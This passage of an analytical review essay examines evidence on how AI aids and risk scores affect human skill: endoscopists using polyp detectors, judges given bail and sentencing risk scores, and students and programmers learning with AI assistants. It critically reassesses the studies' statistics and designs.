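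The difference is also weaker than the published percentages suggest. The reply gives cancer rates of 1.8% and 0.7%, but 31 cancers among 2,356 patients is 1.3%. The percentages look like shares of all the growths found, and the AI group would have had a larger total because the software picks up many small ones. Per patient, adenomas with severe abnormalities were almost as common with AI as without it (72 and 79). The gap in cancers remains, but a simple test gives a p-value of about 0.03 instead of the reported 0.001.

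A Norwegian study by Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, had 13 endoscopists work without an AI detector, then with one, then with it removed altogether. Mori had also worked on the Polish study. The researchers counted colonoscopies in which the endoscopist found a polyp of at least 5 mm, a measure that Norway's national registry uses because it doesn't require a laboratory to examine the tissue.

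| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The inexperienced group, who had each done between 100 and 1,000 colonoscopies, found significantly more polyps with AI. Their odds of finding a polyp were almost the same after AI as before it (an odds ratio of 1.03), once the analysis allowed for who did each procedure. The unadjusted figures misleadingly suggest that they kept more than half of the gain, because three of the seven endoscopists, all with below-average detection rates, did only 14, 17 and 25 procedures in the last phase, so the stronger endoscopists count for more in the final figure.

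The experienced group did not improve with the AI, and their performance did not measurably decline after it was switched off. Their odds ratio for the last phase compared with the first was 0.93, with a confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12. The Polish estimate of 0.69 lies just outside this range, but the range still allows for a fall of about five percentage points. Everyone went through the phases in the same order, so changes over time could have hidden an effect. This matters most for the inexperienced group, who were still learning and might have improved more without AI.

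Pedersen and colleagues think the two studies may both be right, because the Polish endoscopists were still using AI on other days while the Norwegians had stopped. Any bad habits might fade once the AI is gone, which would be good news for a hospital that gives up its detector but not for one where the software is sometimes unavailable. The studies also counted different things, which could explain the disagreement. The Norwegian measure leaves out polyps under 5 mm, and the Polish endoscopists found as many advanced adenomas as before, so their losses may have been mainly among small growths that the Norwegian study would not have counted. Or the experienced Norwegians may have ignored the software, like the late-career Canadians, in which case it had little chance to change them.

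News reports have paid more attention to the Polish result. Lenharo wrote in *Is AI ruining our skills?* (July 2026) that evidence suggested deskilling was "starting to happen" in medicine. For colonoscopy, that evidence is one before-and-after comparison, and two other studies looked for a similar decline and didn't find it.

### Learning with the detector on

Trainees have less skill to lose, so the main risk for them is never-skilling, or failing to develop the skill at all. Calafiore (2026), in *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels*, describes an editorial's warning that trainees could come to depend on a detector, which would hide their weaknesses until it was removed. Levartovsky and Kopylov had a similar concern and recommended that trainees do some sessions without AI.

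Orzeszko and colleagues found the opposite. They compared three Polish endoscopists who had trained with a polyp detector to three who had trained without one. Each had done at least 500 supervised procedures in training. In the first 1,000 colonoscopies that each then did alone and without AI, those who had trained with AI found adenomas in 35.5% of patients, and the others in 30.3%. The gap was proportionally larger for sessile lesions (12.5% against 7.1%), which are flat and easy to miss.

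This comparison is needed to detect never-skilling. Orzeszko and colleagues suggest that trainees learned from frequent alerts to inspect the bowel slowly and thoroughly. The AI-trained endoscopists did take longer to withdraw the endoscope, nine minutes rather than eight, but times were missing for 38% of procedures. Trainees may also learn to recognise subtle polyps from the boxes that mark them on the screen as they appear.

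The study included 6,000 patients but only six trainees, so it is much smaller than it looks as a test of training. The confidence interval for the difference in adenoma detection, 2.9 to 7.6 points, is calculated as if each patient were a separate piece of evidence about training. Orzeszko and colleagues cite research in which trainees' detection rates ranged from 14% to 36%. With so much variation, two groups of three could easily differ by five points whatever their training. The trainees were also not assigned at random, so the more careful ones may have ended up in the AI group. The study is a reason to doubt that training with AI must hold people back, but it is not strong evidence that such training helps.

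### American veterans and the missing test

The largest study avoids many of these problems but addresses a different question. In *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy*, Dominitz, Gawron and McKee (2026) used the gradual introduction of polyp detectors in the US health system for military veterans. The system supplied detectors first to randomly selected facilities. The study compared the 42 of these that had data with 97 control facilities, and the two groups together performed more than 330,000 colonoscopies.

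The adenoma detection rate rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at the facilities with detectors and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% at the control facilities, a difference of 4.9 points in favour of AI. Anything that affected the whole system, such as a harder year or a change in the guidelines, should cancel out, so this is a much better estimate of the global effect than the −3.1 points from the Polish study, which had no control centres. The veterans were very different patients, with far more adenomas to find, but the result makes it less likely that adopting AI generally lowers detection.

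Budzyń and colleagues suspected that earlier trials had overstated the benefit of AI. Twenty randomised trials had shown an average gain of 8.1 points, but using AI on some cases may have made the endoscopists worse than usual on their unassisted ones, which would have inflated the gain. This could not have happened at the control facilities in the veterans' study, which had no detectors, and the gain in that study was smaller, as one would expect if the suspicion were correct. But endoscopists in the study were free to ignore the software or leave it off, which could also explain the smaller gain. According to Calafiore, half of those who answered a survey said that the software gave too many false alarms.

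The veterans' study measured what happened when a detector was available, but did not test how endoscopists performed without it afterwards. Dominitz and colleagues say the effect on skill remains undetermined.

Budzyń and colleagues called for randomised crossover trials, in which endoscopists would work with and without AI in different orders. This would separate the effect of AI from the effects of season, waiting lists and trainees' gradual improvement. None of the Polish, Japanese or Norwegian researchers randomly assigned endoscopists to work with or without AI and then compared their unassisted work.

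The veterans' health system could have made such a comparison by turning off the detectors at the 42 facilities for a few weeks, after a year or so of use, while the control facilities were still waiting for theirs. The difference in detection between the two groups would have estimated the skilling effect directly. Detecting a fall from 28% to 22% takes roughly 800 procedures in each group, or several times that number after allowing for differences between endoscopists and facilities. The control facilities alone did 75,415 procedures in the second period. Some adenomas would have been missed at the 42 facilities during those weeks, but patients there would have had the same care as patients at the other 97.

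## Judges who are given risk scores

Judges have no measure of success comparable to an endoscopist's count of adenomas found, and their decision aids predict events that haven't happened yet. A pretrial risk score ranks defendants by how likely they are to miss a court date or be rearrested before trial. A sentencing risk score ranks convicted people by how likely they are to reoffend. Judges can almost always disregard either score.

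Most risk scores come from a short checklist. Researchers search old court and police records for facts that were associated with later offending, such as youth or previous convictions, and give each fact a number of points. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) describes Kentucky's checklist. Soon after an arrest, an official interviewed the defendant and answered yes-or-no questions about, for example, missed court dates, other pending cases and whether the defendant had a verified local address. Up to 5 points meant low risk, 6 to 13 moderate and 14 to 24 high. The official then phoned a judge, who decided on bail within a few minutes.

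The judge heard the level of risk but not the points. A level shows how a defendant compares with others, but not how many people at that level go on to offend or how much risk a court should accept. Some states have therefore added a recommendation about what to do at each level.

### Kentucky's bail law

Kentucky has scored defendants since 1976, according to the Minneapolis Fed's *Who Decides*. Until June 2011, officials could leave the score out of their phone call to the judge. A new law then required judges to consider the score and recommended that they release low-risk and moderate-risk defendants without money bail. Judges could override the recommendation by giving a reason as brief as "flight risk."

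Judges would have had to change their decisions a lot to follow the law. In Albright's data, about 90% of cases were low or moderate risk, but judges had been granting release without money bail in only 32% of all cases.

The law professor Megan Stevenson published the first study of the results in 2018. The Intercept (2020) reports that the share of people released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points in the months after the law took effect. By the start of 2016, more than half of that gain had disappeared. "Judges were going back to their prior ways," Stevenson said. According to a brief by Stevenson and Doleac (2018), the median judge overruled the recommendation about two thirds of the time.

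Stevenson also found that the total number of people released rose only slightly, presumably because many of those who no longer had to post bail would have paid it. Arrests before trial and missed court dates increased too.

Judges came to follow the advice less over time, which resembles what Wang and Baiocchi call a habituation effect but is the opposite of automation bias. Judges tiring of the same advice may not fully explain the change, because Kentucky used this version of its checklist only until the end of June 2013, so the later years in Stevenson's comparison involve a different score.

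### A recommendation as cover

Many Kentucky judges already knew a defendant's risk level before the law changed, so it is not obvious why a recommendation based on that level should have affected them. Albright suggests that it protected them from blame. A judge who releases someone who then commits a violent crime gets blamed, but can pass some of the blame to the legislature if the release followed an official recommendation. Judges don't face the same blame for jailing a harmless person, because nobody can see what that person would have done if released.

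In Albright's model, a judge demands money bail when

pₘcₘ > p_d c_d,

where pₘ is the chance that the defendant will offend or miss court if released without it, cₘ is what that would cost the judge's reputation, p_d is the chance that the defendant can't pay and stays in jail, and c_d is what detaining the defendant costs the judge. Suppose that pₘ is 20%, p_d is 50%, cₘ is 3 and c_d is 1. The judge compares 0.6 with 0.5 and demands money. If a recommendation to release reduces cₘ to 2, the comparison is 0.4 with 0.5, and the judge releases the defendant. The judge's opinion of the defendant hasn't changed at all.

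To test this, Albright compared low-risk and moderate-risk cases, which received the new recommendation, with high-risk cases, which did not. Release without money bail became about 50% more common in the cases that received the recommendation. Part of that increase came from judges who had not been using the risk levels before and now had to hear them. Albright estimated that judges had already used the levels in about 80% of cases. After adjusting for the other 20%, Albright estimated that the recommendation itself had an effect of 30–40% for defendants near the top of the moderate range. Release without money bail rose by about 15 percentage points even among people facing minor charges with no risk factors, whose low risk was obvious without a score.

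These results are hard to explain if the recommendation only informed judges. They fit the idea that it gave judges cover, but also the possibilities that judges felt they should do what the legislature asked or didn't want to give a reason.

techyes' *Pretrial risk assessment algorithms research* (2024) suggests that cover has limits. Judges said they often deferred to scores on charges they put down to poverty or addiction, where a mistake would do little harm to their reputation. They were more sceptical when the charge was rape or domestic violence. If a score gave reliable cover, judges should value it most in those cases. But they also had a substantive objection, which was that the system gave too little weight to the danger from violent partners without a long criminal record.

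### Sentencing in Virginia

Virginia wanted to make room in its prisons for violent offenders by diverting a quarter of nonviolent offenders to lighter punishments, such as probation. From July 2002, prosecutors or probation officers across the state scored people convicted of drug, theft or fraud offences who would otherwise have faced jail or prison under the sentencing guidelines. If the score was low enough, they ticked a box on the judge's cover sheet to recommend a lighter punishment.

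Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, compared offenders just above and just below the cutoff for a diversion recommendation, who should have been much alike otherwise. Those who narrowly missed a recommendation were 6 percentage points more likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% longer. Even so, judges followed only 44% of the recommendations for diversion, and they diverted 16% of the offenders who had no recommendation. Prosecutors share responsibility for these decisions, since most cases ended in guilty pleas, many with a negotiated sentence.

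Stevenson and Doleac compared sentences before and after Virginia introduced the score, using offenders who weren't eligible for it as a control group. The score had no net effect on how many nonviolent offenders went to jail or prison. Sentences fell by about 7% for the fifth of offenders with the lowest estimated risk and rose by about 10% for the fifth with the highest. Virginia had designed the score only to identify people for lighter punishment, but judges apparently treated the lack of such a recommendation as a reason to be stricter.

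Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that moving prison time from low-risk to high-risk offenders reduced crime, although it would be expected to, because the people most likely to reoffend spend longer locked up. In their main analysis, the share of offenders with a new felony conviction within three years rose by about one percentage point. Most of their other measures showed no significant change. The published version of the study (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) also reports no detectable gain in public safety.

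Judges' leniency towards young offenders is part of the explanation. Being under 30 added 13 points to an offender's score, while five or more previous spells in adult jail or prison added only nine. Judges were 6 to 7 percentage points more likely to divert offenders under 23 than older ones with the same score and recommended sentence. The score still raised young offenders' chance of going to jail or prison by 4 percentage points relative to older offenders. Stevenson and Doleac calculated that the increase would have been 15 percentage points if judges had always followed the recommendations.

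Courts have long considered young people less to blame for their crimes, so this leniency was probably deliberate. If so, a judge who overrode a young offender's high score may have agreed with the prediction and still thought prison was wrong. Researchers who count every such decision as a mistake will overestimate how much better predictions could help.

Some judges may instead have noticed risks that the checklist missed. Stevenson and Doleac checked for this by using machine learning to build their own score. Judges' departures from the official score were unrelated to the new one, so judges did not seem to be correcting errors that the new score could reveal. But the new score was also based on court records, so it couldn't reflect anything a judge learned only from a hearing. Each score explained less than 3% of the variation in who reoffended, although both could separate groups with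 high and low reoffending rates.

A high score on Virginia's separate risk assessment for sex offenders raised the maximum recommended sentence, while a low score left the recommendation unchanged. Yet sentences for rape fell by roughly 24% after the state introduced the assessment. Stevenson and Doleac think a low score may have protected judges who wanted to be lenient, and several judges told them so. This supports Albright's theory of cover with evidence from another state and another kind of decision.

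### Advice that loses influence

The nonviolent score also lost influence in Virginia. The difference in sentences between people just above and just below the cutoff was largest in the first two years, and in most later periods Stevenson and Doleac could not distinguish it from zero. In the early years, judges diverted 45–50% of the offenders the score classed as low-risk. By 2017, the share had gradually fallen to 35–40%.

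Stevenson and Doleac offer two explanations for why judges lost interest in the score. One is that the score was new at first, and training sessions reminded judges to use it. The other is that judges tried it and didn't find it useful. Reminders might restore interest in a useful score, but they wouldn't help if judges had good reason to drop it.

The decline doesn't show that individual judges changed their minds with experience, because the figures are statewide and cover 15 years. Newer judges who never took much interest in the score could have replaced some who did. Stevenson and Doleac checked whether judges' experience was related to how strongly they responded to the score, but the results weren't robust enough to report.

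*Judging Risk*, which combined Virginia sentencing data with a survey of judges, found that judges' use of the risk score varied widely and that their opinions of it were divided. Only half the judges in a statewide survey said they always or almost always considered it, and one remarked, "I also don't go to psychics." Thirty-eight percent said they relied mainly on their own experience.

Studies that cover only the first months after a court adopts a risk score may therefore give too favourable a picture. Sloan, Naufal and Caspers, in *The Effect of Risk Assessment Scores on Judicial Behavior and Defendant Outcomes*, compared defendants booked into jail just before and just after a court system adopted one. After the change, judges released more people without money bail and detained fewer, with no increase in violent reoffending, but Kentucky's early results also looked promising.

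### The same score for different defendants

Defendants who have the same answers get the same score, but judges may not respond to it in the same way. In an earlier version of the Kentucky paper, Albright (2024) reports that Black defendants benefited less from a recommendation to release than white defendants with identical scores, mainly because judges in places with more Black defendants were less likely to follow the recommendations. The gap could therefore arise even if every judge treated Black and white defendants alike. The 2025 version no longer mentions this finding in its abstract or introduction.

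In Virginia, Stevenson and Doleac found that among offenders with high scores, judges were about three percentage points less likely to divert Black offenders than white ones with the same score and recommended sentence. The score didn't measurably change racial disparities across the state, but among the judges who responded to it most, Black offenders' sentences became about 17% longer relative to white offenders'. Stevenson and Doleac treat this as a warning sign but hesitate to generalise from it, because those judges may have differed from their colleagues in other ways.

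One possible cause is selective adherence, which means following advice mainly when it fits what one already believes. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc studied it through three experiments in the Netherlands, reported in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2022). Participants made decisions about teachers with the help of a prediction from either an algorithm or a human expert. In the first experiment, 605 people were no more inclined to follow the algorithm than the expert. In the second, with 904 people, participants were more likely to follow a prediction that matched a group stereotype, whether it came from the algorithm or the expert.

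The third experiment tested 1,345 civil servants and found no selective adherence. It took place shortly after a scandal in which Dutch authorities had used an algorithm with discriminatory results to police childcare benefits. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made civil servants more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but the earlier result might also have been a fluke, or might not apply to people who make official decisions for a living.

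Judges can reasonably follow advice more often when they already agree with it. A judge with strong evidence that a defendant is dangerous should need much more persuading by a low score than one who has almost decided on release. An experiment can isolate prejudice by changing only a detail that shouldn't matter, such as a teacher's ethnic background, but in court records such details are mixed with everything else the judge knew about the case. Stevenson and Doleac describe an experiment that avoided this problem by giving practising judges written cases. Adding a risk assessment widened the gap between the sentences of richer and poorer defendants, perhaps because it brought stereotypes about poor people to mind.

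### Outcomes that nobody sees

To measure a judge's skill at predicting crime, researchers would need to know what every defendant would have done if released, but they can find this out only for the defendants the judge released. If a judge detains 300 of 1,000 defendants, the court's records will contain no rearrests for those 300, whether they were the most dangerous defendants or harmless ones.

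The same gap affects claims about how much better an algorithm would do. In a simulation by Kleinberg and colleagues, replacing judges' bail decisions with an algorithm's cut crime by up to 24% without jailing more people. To produce such a figure, researchers have to estimate how detained defendants would have behaved if released. Where cases are assigned to judges more or less at random, researchers can learn something from the more lenient judges, who release some of the people stricter judges would detain. But there is no such evidence about defendants whom every judge would detain.

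A randomised trial can get further. Suppose a judge sees the score in 1,000 cases chosen at random and not in another 1,000. These are invented results:

| | Without score | With score |
|---|---|---|
| Released and rearrested | 140 | 115 |
| Released and not rearrested | 560 | 535 |
| Detained | 300 | 350 |

Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average, so they should contain about the same number of people who would reoffend if released. Giving the judge the score therefore prevented about 25 arrests and led to the jailing of about 25 people who would not have reoffended. The trial shows this change even though nobody knows what any particular detained person would have done. But it can't show how good the judge's decisions were to begin with, because it is unknown how many of the 300 people detained without the score would have reoffended. It also can't settle whether the change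 was an improvement, since people disagree about how many harmless defendants a court should jail to prevent one crime.

Imai and colleagues reported a trial of this kind in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2023). In Dane County, Wisconsin, a single judge made bail decisions in nearly 1,900 cases and received a risk assessment in about half of them, chosen at random. The assessment had little overall effect on the judge's decisions or on what defendants did afterwards. Ben-Michael and colleagues reanalysed the trial in *Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?* (2025), counting errors much as in the invented example. They found that the assessment did not significantly improve the accuracy of the judge's cash bail decisions, and that the algorithm alone would have made less accurate decisions than the judge. These results are very different from the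 simulation's, though they concern one judge and one scoring system.

The Wisconsin judge decided about half the cases without the score, but habits from the other half may have affected those decisions. Imai and colleagues found no evidence of such spillover but, as Wang and Baiocchi note, acknowledged that their test may have had too little statistical power. The share of cases in which the judge saw the score stayed near one half throughout, which left little variation to analyse. Like other trials that randomise cases, this one couldn't measure a skilling effect.

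A change at US Immigration and Customs Enforcement came closer to switching an aid off. The agency's risk tool used to recommend releasing some detainees, until the agency removed those recommendations. Release rates fell by half, according to a 2024 study by Hausman that Albright describes. The tool's predictions changed at the same time, which may explain part of the fall. The rest could be because officers had depended on the tool to identify people they could safely release, or because they already knew whom to release but no longer had a recommendation to point to if something went wrong.

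## Students and programmers who learn with AI assistants

Studies of learning supply much of the randomised evidence on unassisted performance, because removing an aid is easier with students than with judges who use risk scores. Researchers can give an AI assistant to some classes and not to others, then remove it and set everyone the same test, which takes about an hour. Nearly all of these studies are very short.

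People new to a topic have little skill to lose, so the main risk is never-skilling, or failing to develop the skill in the first place. As with the Polish endoscopy trainees, the test is to compare how learners perform after the assistant is taken away with how people who never had it perform.

### Better practice, worse exams

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish high school. In each of four 90-minute maths sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, and the students worked through practice problems and then took an exam without books or laptops. Each exam problem closely resembled a practice problem, and both the practice and the exam counted towards the students' grades.

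Only the practice differed between classes. Some classes had their textbooks and notes. Others also had GPT Base, a chat window much like ChatGPT that ran on GPT-4. A third group had GPT Tutor, which used the same model with instructions to give hints and never the full solution. Teachers also gave GPT Tutor the correct solution to each problem and a list of common mistakes. In the table, the score for each chatbot group is the average score of the classes without a chatbot plus that chatbot's estimated effect.

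| | Practice problems | Exam without help |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook and notes | 28.4% | 32.1% |
| GPT Base | 42.1% | 26.7% |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5% | 31.7% |

Practice scores were 48% higher with GPT Base and 127% higher with GPT Tutor than without a chatbot. On the exam, students who had practised with GPT Base scored 17% lower than students who had never had a chatbot, a difference of 5.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval about 1 to 10). Students who had used GPT Tutor did about as well as those who had never had one, and the estimate is precise enough to rule out a loss of more than about three percentage points.

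Bastani and colleagues found little evidence that GPT Base harmed students by teaching them wrong methods. When they asked it "What is the answer?" ten times for each of the 57 practice problems, it was right only 51% of the time. If its mistakes had been misleading, students should have done worst on the exam problems that matched the practice problems it got wrong. Logical errors, by far the most common kind, lowered practice scores but had no detectable effect on scores for the matching exam problems. There was weak evidence that arithmetic errors did affect those exam scores.

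The chat records suggest that students with GPT Base missed out on practice. They mostly asked for the answer, and this hardly changed over the four sessions. Students with GPT Tutor sent more messages, and over time they more often tried a problem themselves or asked for help with a step. The GPT Base group didn't realise they had learned less than the others, and the GPT Tutor group overestimated how well they had done on the exam.

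GPT Tutor more than doubled practice scores but did not raise exam scores, so it prevented a loss without teaching students anything extra. In *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* (Dolan, 2026), Alp Sungu, one of the researchers, said they had tested one tool with "fairly simple prompt engineering", and a better tutor might do more. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* reports an experiment with 274 people in which help written by ChatGPT produced a 17% learning gain in maths, compared with about 2% for people who got no help. The comparison group was harder to beat in the Turkish study, where students without a chatbot had their books and notes.

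A tutor that gives hints also protects students only if they can't open an ordinary chatbot in another window. In the Turkish classrooms, a teacher and an assistant watched to make sure nobody opened one, but students doing homework have no such supervision.

### Programmers who met fewer errors

Most jobs keep requiring new skills, and experienced people can also fail to acquire them. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, gave 52 programmers two short tasks using Trio, a library of ready-made Python code for programs that do several things at once. None of the programmers had used Trio before. Half had an assistant running GPT-4o, which could see their code and write the whole solution on request. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for the tasks and then took a quiz without AI.

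The programmers with the assistant finished about two minutes sooner on average than those without it, but the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.39). They also scored an average of 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz (p = 0.01). Anthropic's summary of the trial gives average scores of 50% with the assistant and 67% without, a gap of 17 percentage points, but 4.15 points out of 27 is about 15 percentage points. The summary also describes the participants as "mostly junior", although more than half had been programming for at least seven years.

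Researchers often express such gaps as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individual scores vary. In the programmers' trial d was 0.74, compared with about 0.2 for GPT Base in the Turkish exam. But the programmers' trial had only 26 people in each group, so its result is compatible with any value from about 0.2 to 1.3, and the size of the effect is very uncertain.

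The widest gap was on questions about finding and explaining faults in code. Programmers without the assistant had run into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them alone, which plausibly explains their advantage. Although the unaided group learned more, four of its 26 members ran out of time before finishing the second task, whereas everyone with the assistant finished.

Some features of the trial may have made the assistant look worse. Shen and Tamkin told people to work as fast as they could and paid a flat fee, which rewards letting the assistant write the code. The quiz came straight afterwards and did not involve writing code. Other evidence is less clear. *Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026) cites a meta-analysis of coding studies in which generative AI raised productivity but had no significant effect on learning.

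The harm could also be greater with newer tools. Shen and Tamkin's participants spent up to 11 minutes composing questions, and some reread the instructions to decide what to ask. A coding agent that writes a program from one instruction would remove even that effort. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to harm learning more, but they tested only a chat assistant.

Keeping the comparison group away from AI was also difficult. In an early pilot, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about a quarter still did so after explicit warnings. Shen and Tamkin moved to another recruitment platform and checked screen recordings. Without such checks, an online study could easily have AI users in its comparison group without knowing it.

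### Giving up

People can score poorly without the assistant because they know less or because they don't try. Liu and colleagues tried to measure effort separately in their two experiments on fractions and a third on reading comprehension. Each problem had a "skip" button. Wrong answers carried no penalty and pay didn't depend on the score, so they treated a skip as a decision to give up. In the reading test, they also treated any answer given in under five seconds as giving up, since nobody could have read the texts in that time.

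Researchers recruited 1,222 people across the experiments, and 1,058 passed the checks for attention and basic ability. The reading experiment was as short as the two on fractions and followed the same plan, in which participants could use GPT-5 for five questions and then answered three without it.

| Three problems alone | Solved, after AI | Solved, never had AI | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, never had AI | Cohen's d for solving |
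|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% | −0.45 |
| Fractions, repeat | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% | −0.20 |
| Reading | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% | −0.42 |

People who had used the AI skipped more problems in all three experiments, but the difference was not statistically significant in the repeat of the fraction experiment, which was the better of the two (p = 0.24). Skipped problems counted as wrong. Skipping accounts for at most about half of the gap in scores in each experiment, even if the AI's users could have solved every extra problem they skipped. The rest came from problems they attempted and got wrong.

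Liu and colleagues suggest that an assistant that answers in seconds changes how long people think a problem should take, so that working alone feels harder than it used to. They didn't test this. Some people may just have been annoyed that the AI disappeared without warning. In the repeat, the comparison group also lost a panel of worked examples at that point, but they had already seen the examples, so losing them can't have been very irritating.

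Participants may also have given up on the fraction problems because the results didn't matter to them. Low stakes are unlikely to explain the whole pattern, though, because the Turkish students were working for grades and still did worse after using GPT Base. Another weakness is that one of the three fraction problems in the test had already appeared during practice. People who had solved it by hand may have remembered how, so the test may have partly measured memory of that problem.

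### Asking for answers and asking for explanations

Shen and Tamkin watched the recordings of the programmers who had the assistant and sorted them by how they used it.

| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
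| Had it write code, then asked about the code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code | 7 | 22 min | 65% |

The 12 people in the last three rows averaged about 69%, roughly the same as the programmers with no assistant, while the other 12 averaged about 33%. This difference may not mean that asking for explanations protects learning, because people chose how to use the assistant, and programmers who understood the task better may have asked better questions. The groups are also very small, and the 86% comes from two people.

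Liu and colleagues found a similar result with far more people. In their repeat experiment, 61% of those with the AI said they had used it mainly for answers, and this group later solved 65% of the problems alone. Those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, almost the same as the 77% solved by people who never had the AI.

Participants who had the AI but said they hadn't used it solved 89% of the problems, well above the 77% for people who never had it. Having an AI without using it can't have taught them fractions, so they must have been more able or more motivated to begin with. The four groups had similar pretest scores, but the pretest had only three easy problems and could have missed such differences. If the non-users weren't typical of the participants, those who asked for hints probably weren't either.

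To avoid this problem, Wu, Belem and colleagues changed how people used an assistant, instead of just recording it, by charging for help in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026). They had 124 people work out the order of six objects from five clues, first alone, then for 20 minutes in one of three groups, and then alone again. One group had no help. The other two could click a button to see the correct position of one randomly chosen object, which cost 0.1 of a point in one group and 0.18 in the other. Each solved puzzle earned one point, and points earned money.

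The price of help was random, so its effects are the experiment's best evidence about cause, but that evidence is weak. People asked for help 6.7 times on average when it was cheap and 3.3 times when it was expensive. Between the two unaided phases, people with no help improved by 1.95 correctly placed objects per minute, those with expensive help by 1.66 and those with cheap help by 1.32. Neither the difference in requests nor the difference in improvement between cheap help and no help is significant by the usual standard. Both p-values are just under 0.10 on a one-sided test, which counts only differences in the expected direction.

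The groups differed more clearly in speed. In the last phase, people who had received cheap help took 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for those who had received none and 87 for those who had paid more for it. Cheap help seems to have slowed people down without reducing their accuracy, which was the same in all three groups.

Wu and colleagues' more widely quotable finding is that independent effort mattered more than the number of requests. It is a correlation. They estimated each person's change in ability, δ, with the model

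δ = α₀ + α₁θ + α₂S + error,

where θ is the person's ability at the start and S is the "solo share", the fraction of time on each puzzle that the person spent working before asking for help. The estimate of α₂ was 0.125, with an interval from 0.002 to 0.246, so people with a larger solo share tended to improve more. When the researchers replaced S with the number of requests, the estimate was almost exactly zero.

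The model controls for people's ability at the start but not for how quickly they learn. Someone who learns the puzzles quickly during the middle phase will need help later or not at all, and will therefore have a larger solo share. The independent effort could just as easily be a result of good learning as a cause of it. Learning speed could also explain why people who asked for help had lower final scores. Of the 82 people who could ask, 33 never did, and they may have been the quicker learners.

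AI can also help people learn when the work it takes over isn't the skill they are trying to learn. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), Contractor and Reyes had undergraduates study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay about it in a supervised room, with or without AI. Those who had used AI scored higher on a test of the topic taken without it immediately afterwards, and kept a smaller advantage a week later. They had spent less of their time writing and more of it reading and looking things up, so a test of essay writing might have had a different result. The advantage lasted among students who used the AI as a tutor and faded among those who had it write for them, but the students chose how to use it, so other differences between them may explain this.

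### Telling people how they use the assistant

If people learn less because they ask for complete answers, an assistant could make them notice when they ask. Maier and colleagues tested this with 704 people in Britain, who practised ten fraction problems and then took a six-problem test alone. Their assistant gave only guidance unless someone explicitly asked for the answer, which it then always supplied.

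After each problem, some participants saw a short message that described how they had used the assistant, explained what that meant for their practice, and suggested something to notice about their own understanding. It contained no instruction to ask for less help. The researchers call this metacognitive feedback because it concerns how people think about their own thinking. Other participants got 10 points for a correct answer if they had asked for no more than guidance, 5 if they had asked for an intermediate result, and 1 if they had asked for the answer. A fourth group got both the feedback and the points.

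| Condition | Problems on which people asked for the answer | Test score without AI |
|---|---|---|
| No assistant | – | 65% |
| Assistant only | 18% | 62% |
| Assistant with feedback | 13% | 67% |
| Assistant with points for effort | 15% | 58% |
| Assistant with both | 10% | 64% |

Feedback roughly halved the odds that someone would ask for an answer (an odds ratio of 0.47) and raised the odds of solving a test problem by about half (1.51), or five to six percentage points in the table. About as many people asked for at least one answer with feedback as without it, but after asking for one, people with feedback were less likely to ask for the next one too (56% of the time, compared with 70% without feedback).

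The improvement in test scores is somewhat uncertain. Maier and colleagues used one-sided tests, as they had announced in advance, and got a p-value of 0.030, but the ordinary 95% interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.98 to 2.33, which just includes no effect. People who had feedback did about as well as people who never had an assistant, so the feedback, like GPT Tutor, may have prevented a loss without producing a gain.

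It isn't clear that there was a loss to prevent. People with only the assistant scored three points lower than people without one, a difference that was not statistically significant. Maier and colleagues think this is because their assistant gave answers only on request, and fewer than 40% of those with the assistant alone ever asked for one. They also told participants beforehand that they would take the test without the assistant, which gave them a reason to practise, whereas Liu and colleagues removed the AI without warning. The three-point estimate is imprecise, however, and is compatible with the six-point loss in Liu and colleagues' repeat.

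The points scheme had no detectable benefit. It led people to consult the assistant less often, perhaps even for guidance that might have helped them learn. The points weren't worth money, so a stronger incentive might have had more effect. Feedback seems more promising, particularly because it leaves the assistant unrestricted and gives people no reason to switch to another one. But the experiment lasted one session, and people may stop reading such messages after a few dozen.

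### Calculators in schools

Teachers and parents had the same worry about pocket calculators. Hembree and Dessart combined 79 studies in *Effects of Hand-Held Calculators in Precollege Mathematics Education* (1986). In every grade except fourth, average students who used calculators alongside ordinary teaching became better at paper-and-pencil maths than students who didn't use them. In fourth grade, when American children are nine or ten, sustained calculator use seemed to hold back basic skills.

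Ellington's (2003) later meta-analysis of 54 studies separated tests that allowed calculators from tests that did not. Students who had learned with calculators did better when they could use them in the test. When they couldn't, the results were mixed, but calculators had not hindered the development of their skills. These unassisted results are more reassuring than those for GPT Base.

Bastani and colleagues argue that chatbots differ from calculators in that they can do much more and are often wrong. The unreliability probably matters less for learning than they imply, since they found little sign that GPT-4's mistakes carried over into the exam. Liu and colleagues' participants did worse afterwards even though GPT-5 had given them correct answers.

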